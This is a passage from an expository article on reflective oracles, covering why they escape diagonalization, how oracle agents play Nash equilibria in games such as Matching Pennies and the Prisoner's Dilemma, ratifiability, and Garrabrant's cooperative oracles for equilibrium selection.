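Wyeth and colleagues explain how to fix some of the oracle's answers in advance without introducing errors. We choose a set of machines that call the oracle only about machines in the same set, and we fix answers that are correct for all of them. The theorem then supplies the answers about all other machines. These answers cannot change what the machines in the set do, so the fixed answers remain correct and the whole oracle is reflective. The truth-teller calls the oracle only about itself, so each of its three solutions belongs to some reflective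 oracle.

The looping machine *L* makes no calls, so we can give it any cutoff. The cutoff can even be a number that no ordinary program can calculate, and programs with access to the oracle can then extract its digits. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every probability distribution over infinite sequences of symbols is computable with some reflective oracle. No single oracle works for all distributions, because there are only countably many programs.

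### Why diagonalization fails

According to MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, reflective oracles escape diagonalization because they may answer randomly when the probability equals *p*. This permission has to be narrow, because an oracle that flipped a coin for every answer would avoid contradictions but be useless. It is enough because a call gives the machine only one random bit, not the probability with which it was drawn.

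To refute the oracle, a machine would have to output 1 too rarely whenever the oracle answers 1 too often, and too often whenever the oracle answers 1 too rarely, with no point of balance in between. If a machine makes at most some fixed number of calls, the probability that it outputs 1 is a polynomial in the oracle's answer probabilities, so it changes continuously and can't jump over the threshold. For the liar machine, this probability falls steadily from 1 to 0 as *x* rises from 0 to 1, and at *x* = 0.7 it equals 0.3. *W* has no limit on its calls, and its probability of outputting 1 jumps from 1 to 0 when *x* reaches 1. This happens only because *W* then runs forever, which is exactly when the oracle may fill in the missing probability.

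A machine that could calculate *x* instead of drawing a bit would restore the contradiction. It could output 0 whenever *x* was at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise, so its output would be certain and always the opposite of the oracle's more likely answer.

A machine can estimate a probability by binary search, though it can't read the value directly. If a step reflective oracle answers 1 at *p* = 1/2, the cutoff is in the upper half of the interval, and the next call uses *p* = 3/4. Each call halves the range, so ten calls locate the cutoff to within 1/1024. But the machine has no general way to determine whether the cutoff is exactly *p*, because at a tie the oracle may answer 1 every time, as it does when the cutoff is slightly higher.

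Wyeth and colleagues state that randomization makes the cutoff impossible to determine exactly. This is generally right, but if repeated calls on the same pair return both 0 and 1, the cutoff must be *p*. Repeated calls about the liar machine at 0.3 will almost surely return both. However, a machine cannot use this evidence to contradict the oracle. Suppose a machine *M* calls *O*(*M*, 1/2) until it has seen both answers and then outputs 1. If both answers had positive probability, *M* would always output 1, and the oracle would have to answer 1 every time. So a reflective oracle gives *M* the same answer every time, and *M* runs forever.

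Eisenstat (2017), in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, uses binary search to turn any machine into one that always halts. The new machine works in rounds, starting with the interval from 0 to 1:

1. Ask the oracle whether the original machine outputs 1 with probability above the midpoint of the current interval.
2. Flip a fair coin. On heads, output the oracle's answer and halt.
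3. On tails, keep the upper half of the interval if the answer was 1 and the lower half if it was 0, and start the next round.

The new machine halts with probability 1/2 in each round, so it almost surely halts. With a cutoff of 0.7, the first three answers are 1, 0 and 1. After three rounds it has output 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 and 0 with probability 1/4, and with more rounds the probability of 1 approaches 0.7. In general, the new machine is at least as likely as the original to output 1, and at least as likely to output 0.

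Diagonalization shows that there is no computable list of all the ordinary programs that take a number and always output 0 or 1. With a reflective oracle, applying Eisenstat's conversion to every machine gives a complete list of the always-halting machines, if we count two machines as the same when they give each output with the same probability. This list includes the contrarian machine, which takes *n* and outputs the opposite of what the *n*th machine outputs on *n*. If the contrarian machine is the *i*th in the list, then on input *i* it must output 0 and 1 with equal probability. There is no contradiction, because it can output each with probability 1/2.

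### How a reflective oracle differs from a halting oracle

A reflective oracle, unlike a halting oracle, answers questions about machines that can consult it, but its answers don't reveal whether a machine halts. For example, *W* runs forever, and the oracle gives the same answer about it as about a machine that outputs 1.

By the diagonal argument, as Fallenstein notes, no oracle can reliably report whether the machines that use it will halt. This leaves the possibility that a reflective oracle could settle the halting problem for ordinary programs. Leike and colleagues prove that no single machine can do this with every reflective oracle. Suppose there were a machine *H* that, given any ordinary program and run with any reflective oracle, outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 if the program halts and below 1/2 if it does not. The contradiction takes four steps:

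1. Choose a reflective oracle *O* that is limit-computable. A later theorem shows that such an oracle exists.
2. Ask *O* whether *H* outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 for a given program. This probability is never exactly 1/2, so the answer is certain, and *O* now acts as a halting oracle.
3. Use it to calculate the answer probabilities of *O* itself to within 1/3. For each guess in the computable sequence that converges to a probability, an ordinary program can search for a later guess that differs from it by more than some small amount. The halting oracle reveals whether this search ever succeeds. When it doesn't, the current guess is close enough.
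4. Build a machine *D* that calculates, in this way, the probability that *O*(*D*, 1/2) is 1. *D* outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The output of *D* is certain, so *O* must answer (*D*, 1/2) with certainty too, and an error of 1/3 is too small to confuse 0 with 1. *D* therefore outputs the opposite of the correct answer, which is a contradiction.

*D* succeeds where the liar machine fails because it calculates the oracle's probability instead of sampling from it. Leike and colleagues explain their result by noting that the oracle can randomize, which removes enough information to keep halting undecidable.

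The theorem concerns what every reflective oracle can do, but some can do more. The construction of Wyeth and colleagues yields a reflective oracle whose cutoff for the looping machine *L* has *n*th binary digit 1 if the *n*th ordinary program halts and 0 if it does not. This cutoff is irrational, since otherwise its digits would eventually repeat and an ordinary program could compute them. The binary search therefore never meets a tie, so a machine with this oracle can determine whether any ordinary program halts. The information comes entirely from the choice of cutoff for *L*, which the reflection conditions allow but do not require.

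## Agents that choose by asking the oracle, and why they play Nash equilibria

A reflective oracle compares a machine's probability of outputting 1 with a threshold. An agent choosing between two actions compares their expected payoffs. Fallenstein and colleagues express this second comparison as an oracle query, so their agent can choose with a single call. When several of these agents share a world, their choices form a Nash equilibrium.

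### An agent inside its world

Let World be a probabilistic oracle machine that simulates everything that happens and returns a description of the outcome. The agent is a program *A* that runs inside the simulation and outputs an action, 0 or 1. For example, World might run *A* and return $20 if the action is 0 and $15 if it is 1.

The agent may not know which world it is in. If it assigns probabilities to several hypotheses, each with its own world program, World can draw one hypothesis according to those probabilities and run its program. The randomness in World then includes the agent's own uncertainty.

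To compare its actions, the agent needs a program World(*a*) that returns what would happen if it took action *a*. In the example, World(0) returns $20 and World(1) returns $15. For a robot in a simulated physical world, World(*a*) could replace the signal from the robot's decision-making component with *a* and let everything else run as before. World(*a*) must agree with World when *a* is the action the agent really takes.

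Causal decision theory recommends the action whose effects have the highest expected utility. We assume that utilities are rational numbers from 0 to 1, and that World(0) and World(1) halt with probability 1. The agent can't just run both programs many times and average the results, because the world may contain another agent that does the same, and then neither would ever finish. Instead, let *E* be the following machine:

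1. Run World(1) once, and let *u*(1) be the utility of the outcome.
2. Run World(0) once, and let *u*(0) be the utility of the outcome.
3. Output 1 with probability (*u*(1) − *u*(0) + 1)/2, and otherwise output 0.

The difference between the utilities lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving the result gives a number between 0 and 1. Expectation is linear, so over all runs *E* outputs 1 with probability (*U*(1) − *U*(0) + 1)/2, where *U*(*a*) is the expected utility of World(*a*). This probability is above 1/2 if action 1 is better, below 1/2 if action 0 is better, and 1/2 if they are equally good.

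The agent *A* outputs *O*(*E*, 1/2). It chooses a best action exactly when the oracle satisfies the reflection conditions for this one query. These conditions require the oracle to answer 1 if *E* outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, which is when action 1 is better, and 0 if the probability is below 1/2, which is when action 0 is better. At exactly 1/2, the oracle may give either answer, and both actions are equally good.

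If we measure utility in units of $20, the two actions in the example are worth 1 and 0.75, so *E* outputs 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes the $20. If action 1 paid $19.99, *E* would output 1 with probability 0.49975, and the oracle would still have to answer 0 every time. An agent that relied on simulation would need a great many samples to detect such a small difference.

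With more than two actions, the agent compares action 0 with action 1, then the winner with action 2, and so on. Each winner is at least as good as every action compared so far, so the last one is a best action. Ties can still produce any mixture of the tied actions. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent plays each action a third of the time if the oracle picks each of the first two actions with probability 1/2 and then picks the third action over the winner with probability 1/3.

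### Several agents in one world

Now let *n* agents *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ run in the same world, each with two actions and its own utility function. Agent *i*'s counterfactual program Worldᵢ(*a*) runs all the other agents as usual but uses *a* in place of agent *i*'s output. The machine *E*ᵢ compares Worldᵢ(1) with Worldᵢ(0), and *A*ᵢ outputs *O*(*E*ᵢ, 1/2).

*E*₁ runs *A*₂, whose code contains *E*₂, which runs *A*₁. Kleene's theorem lets us write programs that refer to each other in this way. They do not loop, because each agent passes the code of its machine *E*ᵢ to the oracle instead of running it. The agent then receives one bit and halts, so any other program can safely run the agent.

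Let *s*ᵢ be the probability that *A*ᵢ outputs 1, and consider the ordinary game in which player *i*'s payoff for a list of actions is its expected utility when the agents take those actions. The strategies (*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) are a Nash equilibrium of this game if and only if the oracle is reflective on the *n* queries (*E*ᵢ, 1/2).

The proof relies on separate oracle calls being independent. When *E*ᵢ runs the other agents, their outputs are independent draws with probabilities *s*ⱼ, as if the other players used those mixed strategies. The expected utility of Worldᵢ(*a*) is then player *i*'s expected payoff for *a* against those strategies. By the result for one agent, the oracle is reflective on (*E*ᵢ, 1/2) exactly when *A*ᵢ gives positive probability only to best actions, which means *s*ᵢ is a best response. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when this holds for every player.

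A reflective oracle satisfies the conditions for all queries, so agents that share one always play an equilibrium. Conversely, every equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs comes from some reflective oracle. To construct one, we let World return the list of actions and set the oracle's answers to the *n* queries to the equilibrium probabilities. These answers are correct by the theorem. The machines *E*ᵢ call the oracle only on these *n* queries, so we can choose its other answers without affecting the machines, as in the earlier extension result. A game with several equilibria therefore has a reflective oracle for each, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer any of them.

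### Matching Pennies

Let 1 stand for heads and 0 for tails, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. The first player wants a match. Heads wins with probability *s*₂ and tails with probability 1 − *s*₂, so *E*₁ outputs 1 with probability

(*s*₂ − (1 − *s*₂) + 1)/2 = *s*₂.

The second player wants a mismatch, so heads wins with probability 1 − *s*₁ and tails with probability *s*₁. By the same calculation, *E*₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − *s*₁.

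If *s*₂ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to make the first player choose heads every time. Then *E*₂ would never output 1, and *s*₂ would be 0. If *s*₂ were below 1/2, the first player would always choose tails, *E*₂ would always output 1, and *s*₂ would be 1. So *s*₂ must be 1/2. The second player can randomize only if the oracle can randomize its answer about *E*₂, which requires 1 − *s*₁ to be 1/2 as well. With any reflective oracle, both players therefore choose heads half the time.

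Once *s*₂ is 1/2, heads and tails are equally good for the first player, so the condition on its own query, *E*₁, allows any *s*₁. The condition on *E*₂ rules out every value of *s*₁ except 1/2, so the first player must mix evenly.

### Turning queries into a game

Fallenstein and colleagues also give the reverse construction, which turns a set of queries into a game whose equilibria provide correct answers. The set must be finite. It must also be closed, meaning that its machines call the oracle only on queries in the set, and bounded, meaning that no machine in it makes more than some fixed number *B* of calls. For *n* queries (*M*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ), the game has *n*(2*B* + 1) players with two actions each.

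Each query has a main player, and the probability *x*ᵢ that this player plays 1 will be the oracle's probability of answering 1. The player should prefer 1 when *M*ᵢ outputs 1 with probability above *p*ᵢ, and 0 when that probability is below *p*ᵢ. So playing 0 always gives a payoff of *p*ᵢ, and playing 1 should give an expected payoff equal to the probability that *M*ᵢ outputs 1.

Because the number of calls is bounded, that probability is a polynomial in *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ. For example, if a machine outputs 1 only when two calls on the same query both return 1, its probability is *x*². A payoff depends on the players' actions in a single play of the game, and one action by a main player can't represent two independent calls. A main player's payoff for playing 1 also can't use its own action as a sample of how it usually plays, because that action is then always 1.

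The construction therefore gives each main player *B* copy players, and each copy player an auxiliary player:

- The copy player receives 1 if it matches its auxiliary player, and 0 otherwise.
- The auxiliary player receives 1 if it matches the main player and the copy player does not, and 0 otherwise.

In equilibrium, each copy player must play 1 with the same probability as its main player. Suppose the main player plays 1 with probability *q* and the copy player with probability *r*. The auxiliary player earns *r*(1 − *q*) on average by playing 0 and *q*(1 − *r*) by playing 1, so playing 0 earns it *r* − *q* more. If *r* were greater than *q*, the auxiliary player would always play 0 and the copy player would match it, so *r* would be 0, which contradicts *r* > *q*. If *r* were less than *q*, both would always play 1, so *r* would be 1, which contradicts *r* < *q*. So *r* equals *q*.

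The copies provide the independent samples needed for the payoffs. A term such as 3*x*² adds 3 to the main player's payoff for playing 1 when two particular copies both play 1.

The smallest interesting case is the liar machine, which outputs 1 − *O*(*M*, 0.3). It has one query and makes one call, so the game has three players. The main player receives 0.3 for playing 0. For playing 1, it receives 1 if the copy player plays 0, and 0 otherwise. Let *x* be the probability that the main player plays 1, which is also the probability that the copy player does. The main player's average payoff for playing 1 is then 1 − *x*. If *x* were below 0.7, the main player would always play 1, and if it were above 0.7, it would always play 0. The only equilibrium therefore has *x* = 0.7, the probability we found earlier for the oracle's answer, with the auxiliary player mixing evenly so that the copy player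 is willing to mix. Without the copy player, the main player's payoff for playing 1 would depend on its own action and always be 0, so it would always play 0.

For these sets of queries, Nash's theorem is enough to prove that correct answers exist, and any algorithm that finds equilibria can find the answers. But converting a game to queries and back can add players. In Matching Pennies, *E*₁ runs the second player twice, once for each of its own actions, and *E*₂ does the same with the first player. That makes two queries with two calls each, so the two-player game becomes a ten-player game. The construction doesn't cover machines with no limit on their calls, but the general existence proof does.

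### How special are the players?

Classical game theory begins with a list of players, whereas the agent here begins with a world program that need not mark which parts are other agents. The agent can even be unsure whether there are any. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defended the same attitude, writing that the acts of other agents are "just facts about an uncertain world" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, 2015).

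An example in Gibbard's *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992) supports this view, since it has the structure of a game but only one player. Suppose smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, which also makes them reckless enough to smoke. The higher the probability you give to smoking, the more likely you are to have the gene. A world program can model this by calling the oracle on the agent's own query and giving the agent the gene if the answer is 1, where 1 means smoking. Let smoking be worth 1 without the gene and 0 with it, and let not smoking be worth 0.8. If the agent smokes with probability *x*, smoking has expected utility 1 − *x*. The two options are equally good only at *x* = 0.2, and the argument used for Matching Pennies shows that the agent must smoke with this probability. Gibbard is unsure what is rational here, but he argues that the peculiarities of mixed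 strategies can arise whenever a choice is evidence about something it cannot affect, whether or not that something is a rational opponent.

However, the agent's own action is still special, because someone has to supply World(*a*). World(*a*) only has to agree with World on the action the agent actually takes, so it can be wrong about the others. In the $20 example, suppose World(0) mistakenly returns $10. The agent then takes action 1 and receives $15, which matches World(1), so the requirement is met and the mistake goes undetected.

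A game from Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, shows that this freedom includes a disputed question in decision theory. The first number in each cell is your payoff:

| | Other player chooses B1 | Other player chooses B2 |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A1 | 3, 10 | 0, 1 |
| You choose A2 | 10, 1 | 2, 10 |

You expect the other player to anticipate your choice and respond as well as possible, playing B1 if you choose A1 and B2 if you choose A2. If World(*a*) holds the other player's choice fixed, A2 is better in both columns, so you choose it. The other player chooses B2, and you get 2. If World(*a*) lets the other player's choice vary with yours, A1 gives 3 and A2 gives 2, so you choose A1 and get 3. Both versions correctly describe the action you take, so a reflective oracle would work with either one.

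Harper considers A2 correct, because a game with simultaneous moves assumes that your choice has no causal influence on the other player's. Gibbard defends this use of counterfactuals with an example. You have won prizes of $58 and $67, and can collect them only if you mark the correct total on a multiple-choice test. You know you are good at arithmetic, so you can accept that if you are going to conclude the total is $130, then it is $130. But marking $130 for that reason would be wishful thinking, because marking it would not change the total. The Nash theorem uses counterfactuals in the same way, since Worldᵢ(*a*) changes player *i*'s action and leaves the other agents unchanged. The theorem therefore does without the list of players, but keeps causal decision theory's account of what an action can change.

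The agents also need to share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues object that the usual appeal to Nash equilibrium leaves it unclear why players should learn to play any particular one. This problem does not arise for agents with a common oracle, because the oracle's answers already determine an equilibrium and every agent's world model includes that oracle. Suppose Ann and Bob each win only if they choose the same side, but they consult different reflective oracles and each assumes the other uses the same one they do. Ann's oracle might put both players on the left, while Bob's puts both on the right. Each then makes the best choice according to their own model, and both lose. The shared oracle therefore replaces classical game theory's assumption that players have correct beliefs about one another's strategies with an assumption about the laws of their world.

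### Self-ratification

Causal decision theory already had a similar idea, called ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if it maximizes causal expected utility once the agent takes into account the evidence that it is performing that act. In Harper's notation, *U*_*A*(*A*′) is the expected utility of act *A*′ for someone who assumes they will do *A*, and *A* is ratifiable if *U*_*A*(*A*) is at least *U*_*A*(*A*′) for every alternative *A*′. James Joyce and Allan Gibbard, whose work Fallenstein and colleagues cite, use ratifiability to justify mixed equilibria.

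The standard illustration is a man who can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and who will meet Death tonight if they are in the same city. Death predicts people well, so if the man decides to stay, he has evidence that Death will come to Damascus, and leaving looks better. The reverse holds if he decides to leave. Neither choice is self-ratifying, but tossing a coin is, provided that Death can't predict how it lands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* applies the same reasoning to Matching Pennies between good predictors, where a coin toss by each player is self-ratifying and the pair of tosses is a Nash equilibrium.

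An oracle agent reaches the same mixture without deliberating. In the accounts of deliberation that Harper discusses, the man leans towards Damascus, recalculates, leans towards Aleppo, and ends up stuck at a probability of one half for each city. The oracle agent calls the oracle once and acts on the answer. It does not update on its own choice, because the reflection conditions already ensure that the probabilities of all the agents' choices are mutually consistent. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore claim only that their conditions are "similar to self-ratification".

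The two ideas also have similar existence proofs. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, applies Kakutani's theorem to the correspondence that sends each mixture of acts to the mixtures that would be best for someone who had chosen it. His proof assumes that randomizing does not itself lower utility, and that the evidence from choosing a mixture is the corresponding mixture of the evidence from choosing each pure act, so randomizing is not a sign of anything further.

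Halpern gives an example in which the assumption about evidence fails. A predictor puts $1,000 in a red box or a blue box, whichever he thinks you will not take. If he predicts that you will randomize, he puts the money in the red box. No act is ratifiable, because choosing red is evidence that the money is in the blue box, while choosing blue or randomizing is evidence that it is in the red box.

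A predictor that is itself an oracle machine can't do this, because it can only sample your choice. Suppose it calls the oracle on your query ten times and puts the money in the blue box if all ten answers are "red", and in the red box otherwise. If you choose red with probability *x*, the money is in the blue box with probability *x*¹⁰. The two boxes are equally good when *x*¹⁰ = 1/2, so a reflective oracle makes you choose red about 93.3% of the time. With more calls, this probability gets closer to 1, but there is always a solution because the predictor's behaviour varies continuously with *x*. A predictor that kept calling until it got both answers would run forever against someone who never randomizes, so it is ruled out by the agent's definition, which requires World(*a*) to halt.

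Ratification does not explain why a player would choose a mixed strategy, which Gibbard describes as "uniquely but weakly self-ratifying". In Matching Pennies, a player who mixes evenly regards heads, tails and every mixture as equally good, so it has no reason of its own to choose the even mixture. Gibbard considers the possibility that players need not randomize at all, as long as each is suitably uncertain about what the other will do. With the oracle, the players do randomize. Rationality does not require the individual player to mix evenly, but the mixture occurs because the oracle's answer about the player's opponent would otherwise be wrong.

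### Is perfect rationality still unattainable?

Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, concluded that it is, because a machine cannot predict its opponents perfectly while it plays against them. Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, made this point formal by proving that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, even if we consider only opponents that are also trying to optimize.

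Gibbard reaches a similar conclusion with two robots that play *ampeh*, a Ghanaian jumping game with the same structure as Matching Pennies. The robots can see each other's programs, but at least one is not a powerful enough reasoner to predict the other in time. This applies to any pair of programs that cannot truly randomize, so no such program is an ideally powerful reasoner.

Oracle agents are consistent with the claim that it is impossible to predict every individual choice. In Matching Pennies, each agent picks the losing side half the time, but it has the correct probabilities for its opponent's move, and its choice is optimal given those probabilities. If perfect rationality means maximizing expected utility with correct probabilities, these agents are perfectly rational despite this limit on prediction.

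The oracle supplies both randomness and the opponent's probabilities. Randomness alone would not be enough. Two programs written for Matching Pennies can play it well using coin flips, but a general-purpose player has to work out its opponent's probabilities, and two players cannot both do this by simulating each other. By the usual diagonal argument, no ordinary program can replace the oracle, even with coin flips, so Binmore's conclusion still holds for players that are ordinary programs.

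## Which fixed point: equilibrium selection and cooperation

An oracle agent has correct probabilities for the other agents' actions, but different oracles can make different probabilities correct. Having several fixed points did no harm for the truth-teller, because nothing depended on its output, but in a game it can leave every player with half the payoff they could have had, or less.

### A coordination game with three solutions

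Two players each choose action 0 or 1. Both receive 1 if both choose 1, both receive 1/2 if both choose 0, and they receive nothing if their choices differ. If the second player chooses 1 with probability *s*₂, then action 1 is worth *s*₂ to the first player and action 0 is worth (1 − *s*₂)/2. The machine *E*₁ that compares them outputs 1 with probability

(*s*₂ − (1 − *s*₂)/2 + 1)/2 = (1 + 3*s*₂)/4,

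which is above 1/2 exactly when *s*₂ is above 1/3. In that case the first player always chooses 1, so the second does too. If *s*₂ is below 1/3, both always choose 0. If *s*₂ is exactly 1/3, the first player is indifferent, but the second is willing to mix only if *s*₁ is also 1/3.

So the probability of action 1 can be 0, 1/3 or 1, and there is a reflective oracle for each. The players get 1 each when both choose 1, and 1/2 each when both choose 0. When each chooses 1 with probability 1/3, their choices differ four times out of nine, and each gets only 1/3 on average. Players who adjusted to each other over time would be unlikely to stay at 1/3, since the slightest drift upwards would make action 1 the better choice for both. But the conditions on a reflective oracle don't involve any such adjustment, and they allow 1/3 just as they allow 0 and 1.

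An agent whose oracle has settled on 0 makes no mistake by choosing 0, because its opponent will also choose 0 and switching to 1 would gain the agent nothing. Even if the agent could work out that a better solution exists, its program has no way to act on that knowledge.

### Does the oracle hide the problem?

Nash's theorem also guarantees that an equilibrium exists without determining which one is played, and choosing among equilibria is an old problem in game theory. Fallenstein and colleagues set out to give classical game theory a foundation. Every equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle, so their agents can play any equilibrium that classical players can. On this defence, the ambiguity is part of the game, and a theory that removed it would no longer be a foundation for classical game theory.

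The complaint is that oracles hide an ambiguity that classical game theory leaves visible. Someone who analyses the coordination game classically finds three equilibria and has to argue for one of them. Agents with an oracle see no ambiguity, because whoever describes their world has already picked an equilibrium for every game in it, probably without noticing. Wyeth and colleagues openly describe the oracle as selecting "a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs, and they say Nash equilibria arise naturally only insofar as it is natural to give players a common oracle.

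Equilibrium selection involves two questions: how the players come to expect the same equilibrium, and which equilibrium it will be. The shared oracle settles the first by assumption and leaves the second open. The defence is right that oracle agents are no worse off than anyone else on the second question. But the complaint is sound about the first, which may be harder for real players because they have to find out what others expect.

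### Why oracle agents defect against their own copies

The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, so choosing a different oracle cannot make the players cooperate. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the first and second players cooperate, and let their payoffs be 2*q* − *p* and 2*p* − *q*. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect.

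We add 1 to these payoffs and divide by 3 so that they lie between 0 and 1. Cooperating then lowers a player's utility by 1/3 whatever the other player does. Since 1 stands for cooperation, each comparison machine outputs 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3. This is below 1/2, so every reflective oracle returns 0 and both agents defect.

The result is the same when the opponent is an exact copy, even if the agent's model of the world contains its own code twice. This follows from the assumption that World₁(*a*) replaces the first player's output with *a* and runs the second player's program unchanged. The copy is then equally likely to cooperate in World₁(1) and World₁(0), so its probability of cooperating cancels when the agent compares the two. Neither the oracle nor ignorance about the copy causes the result.

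Suppose World₁(*a*) put *a* in both places instead. Cooperating would be worth 1 and defecting 0 on the original scale, so the comparison machine would output 1 with probability 2/3 and both copies would cooperate. As with Harper's game, the reflection conditions also allow this model, but causal decision theory rejects it.

### Choosing the oracle for the players' benefit

*Reflective oracles and superationality* examines whether agents with oracles can do better than Nash equilibrium. An agent can use its oracle for something other than maximizing expected utility. For example, it can cooperate with exactly the probability that its opponent does, by applying Eisenstat's conversion to the opponent's program. Such an agent defects against a defector. Two such agents can cooperate with any common probability from 0 to 1, depending on the oracle. Both would prefer 1, but some oracles result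 in 0.

Garrabrant (2017) proposed choosing the oracle by a version of Pareto optimality in *Cooperative Oracles*, a series of posts describing joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no permitted alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. The criterion only chooses among fixed points, because the oracle must still describe every program correctly. In the coordination game it picks the solution worth 1 to each player, but two causal agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma still defect.

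The bargaining post of *Cooperative Oracles* states the idea for a game with finitely many players. Each player has a continuous utility function and a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited, which may include outcomes in which it exploits others. Each fair set must come from a correspondence with a closed graph that maps every outcome to a nonempty, convex set of the player's own mixed strategies, called the permitted responses. An outcome is in the fair set if the player's strategy in that outcome is a permitted response to it. If the permitted responses are the best responses, the outcomes that are fair to everyone are exactly the Nash equilibria.

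To prove existence, we combine the players' correspondences into a single correspondence on outcomes. By Kakutani's theorem, the fixed points of this correspondence form a nonempty, compact set. These are the outcomes that are fair to everyone. Among them, we keep those best for the first player, then among those the ones best for the second player, and so on. Any outcome that remains is Pareto optimal among the fair ones.

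Three examples use the Prisoner's Dilemma above:

- Each player feels exploited if the other gets more. The fair sets are *p* ≤ *q* and *q* ≤ *p*, so both players must cooperate equally often. The only Pareto optimum is full cooperation.
- Each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit it falls short of 1.1, it wants the other to get 0.1 less than 0.8. The first player's condition works out as *p* ≤ (23 + 40*q*)/70, and the second's is the same with *p* and *q* exchanged. The only Pareto optimum is *p* = *q* = 23/30, where each gets about 0.77.
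- The first player is as in the first example, and the second always cooperates. Now *q* is 1 and *p* can be anything. Every value of *p* is Pareto optimal, from full cooperation to a payoff of 2 for the first player and −1 for the second.

In the second example, incompatible ideas of fairness reduce both players' payoffs, but negotiations don't collapse. Each gets slightly less than the 0.8 it was offered, so a player gains nothing by being greedy towards someone equally greedy. The third example shows that the criterion can leave almost everything undecided. It also doesn't help when one player prefers that both go left and the other prefers that both go right, because both equilibria are Pareto optimal.

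The result also depends heavily on the agents' exact programs. If one agent copies its opponent's probability of cooperating and the other cooperates slightly less often than its opponent whenever it can, the only fixed point is mutual defection. If each agent instead cooperates with the other's probability plus ε, up to a maximum of 1, both must cooperate fully with any reflective oracle. However, such an agent also cooperates with probability ε against a constant defector. According to the discussion below the bargaining post, cooperative oracles grew out of a search for an agent that would cooperate with itself under every reflective oracle and never be exploited, even by ε. Cooperative oracles avoid the need for such an agent by dropping the requirement that cooperation hold under every reflective oracle.

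### Spectators and endless chains

Ordinary Pareto optimality doesn't help us choose between reflective oracles, because an oracle has to serve every machine at once. For every machine with a utility function, there is another with the opposite utility function, so any change that helps one machine hurts another. Even one extra player can cause this problem. If we add a third player to the Prisoner's Dilemma who has no choices and whose utility is minus the sum of the other two players' utilities, every outcome becomes Pareto optimal, including mutual defection.

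The stratified version in *Cooperative Oracles* ignores the spectator by asking who depends on whom. A player depends on the players whose actions affect its utility or its idea of fairness, on the players those depend on, and so on. A change is a stratified improvement for a player if it meets three conditions:

1. The player is better off.
2. Nobody that the player depends on is worse off.
3. Everyone who does not depend on the player acts as before.

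The spectator depends on the two prisoners, but they do not depend on the spectator. So their defection is never an improvement for the spectator in this sense, and full cooperation is again the only solution for the agents in the first example. With finitely many players, a stratified optimum always exists. To find one, we take a group whose members depend only on one another, choose a Pareto optimum for that group, hold it fixed, and continue with the remaining players.

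With infinitely many players, there may be no group to start from. Suppose there is a player for every integer. Each wants a high probability of outputting 1, but must use half the previous player's probability unless that probability is 0, in which case it may use any. Either all the probabilities are 0, or there is a first player with a positive probability and the values halve from there on. In both cases, some player further back could switch from 0 to 1 without affecting anyone it depends on, so no outcome is a stratified optimum.

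Garrabrant therefore settles for limits of stratified optima and proves that such a limit always exists. In the example, it is the outcome in which everyone has probability 0, which is approached as the first positive player moves further and further back. This is the worst possible result for every player. Garrabrant considers the weakening natural because the players respond to one another only in a roughly continuous way.

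A reader found a more damaging problem. Suppose the spectator has to give an extra 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility to one of the two prisoners and can choose which. Everyone now depends on everyone, the payoffs still add up to zero, and every outcome in which the prisoners cooperate equally often is a stratified optimum again. The prisoners should obviously still ignore the spectator. Garrabrant agreed and replied that he and his colleagues had not found a better notion of dependency. One program depends on another if it calls the oracle about that program, a definition that the introduction to *Cooperative Oracles* describes as "clunky" and "syntactic". A call whose answer the program throws away counts as much as one that decides its action. The introduction also leaves open how an agent should decide what is fair.

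### From chosen outcomes back to oracles

These theorems select an outcome of a game, but the aim was to select an oracle. Garrabrant had planned to connect the two but stopped the series because a co-author was going to write a formal paper. When someone asked years later whether the paper existed, he said he did not intend to return to the subject and pointed to another researcher's work.

In January 2018, *Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* reported partial success. The existence proof carries over to the space of oracles, but showing that some oracle produces a particular chosen outcome requires each player's strategy to be a continuous function of the other players' probabilities. An exact best response is not continuous. In Matching Pennies, it jumps when the opponent's probability of heads passes 1/2, so the theorem covers only a player whose strategy changes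 very quickly but continuously near that point.

Kakutani's weaker conditions cannot replace continuity if a player's permitted responses are whatever its program could do under different oracles, because the set of those responses may not be convex. The post gives a counterexample. Player A flips a fair coin, so the oracle may answer the query (A, 1/2) with any probability *x* of returning 1. Player B calls the oracle on this query and plays move 3 if the answer is 0. Otherwise it calls again, and plays move 1 if the answer is 1 and move 2 if it is 0. The three moves have probabilities *x*², *x*(1 − *x*) and 1 − *x*. For *x* = 1/2 these are 25%, 25% and 50%, and for *x* = 1 they are 100%, 0 and 0. A convex set would also contain an even mixture of the two, which is 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%. No oracle produces this mixture, because a first probability of 62.5% requires *x* to be about 0.79, which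 makes the second about 16.6%.

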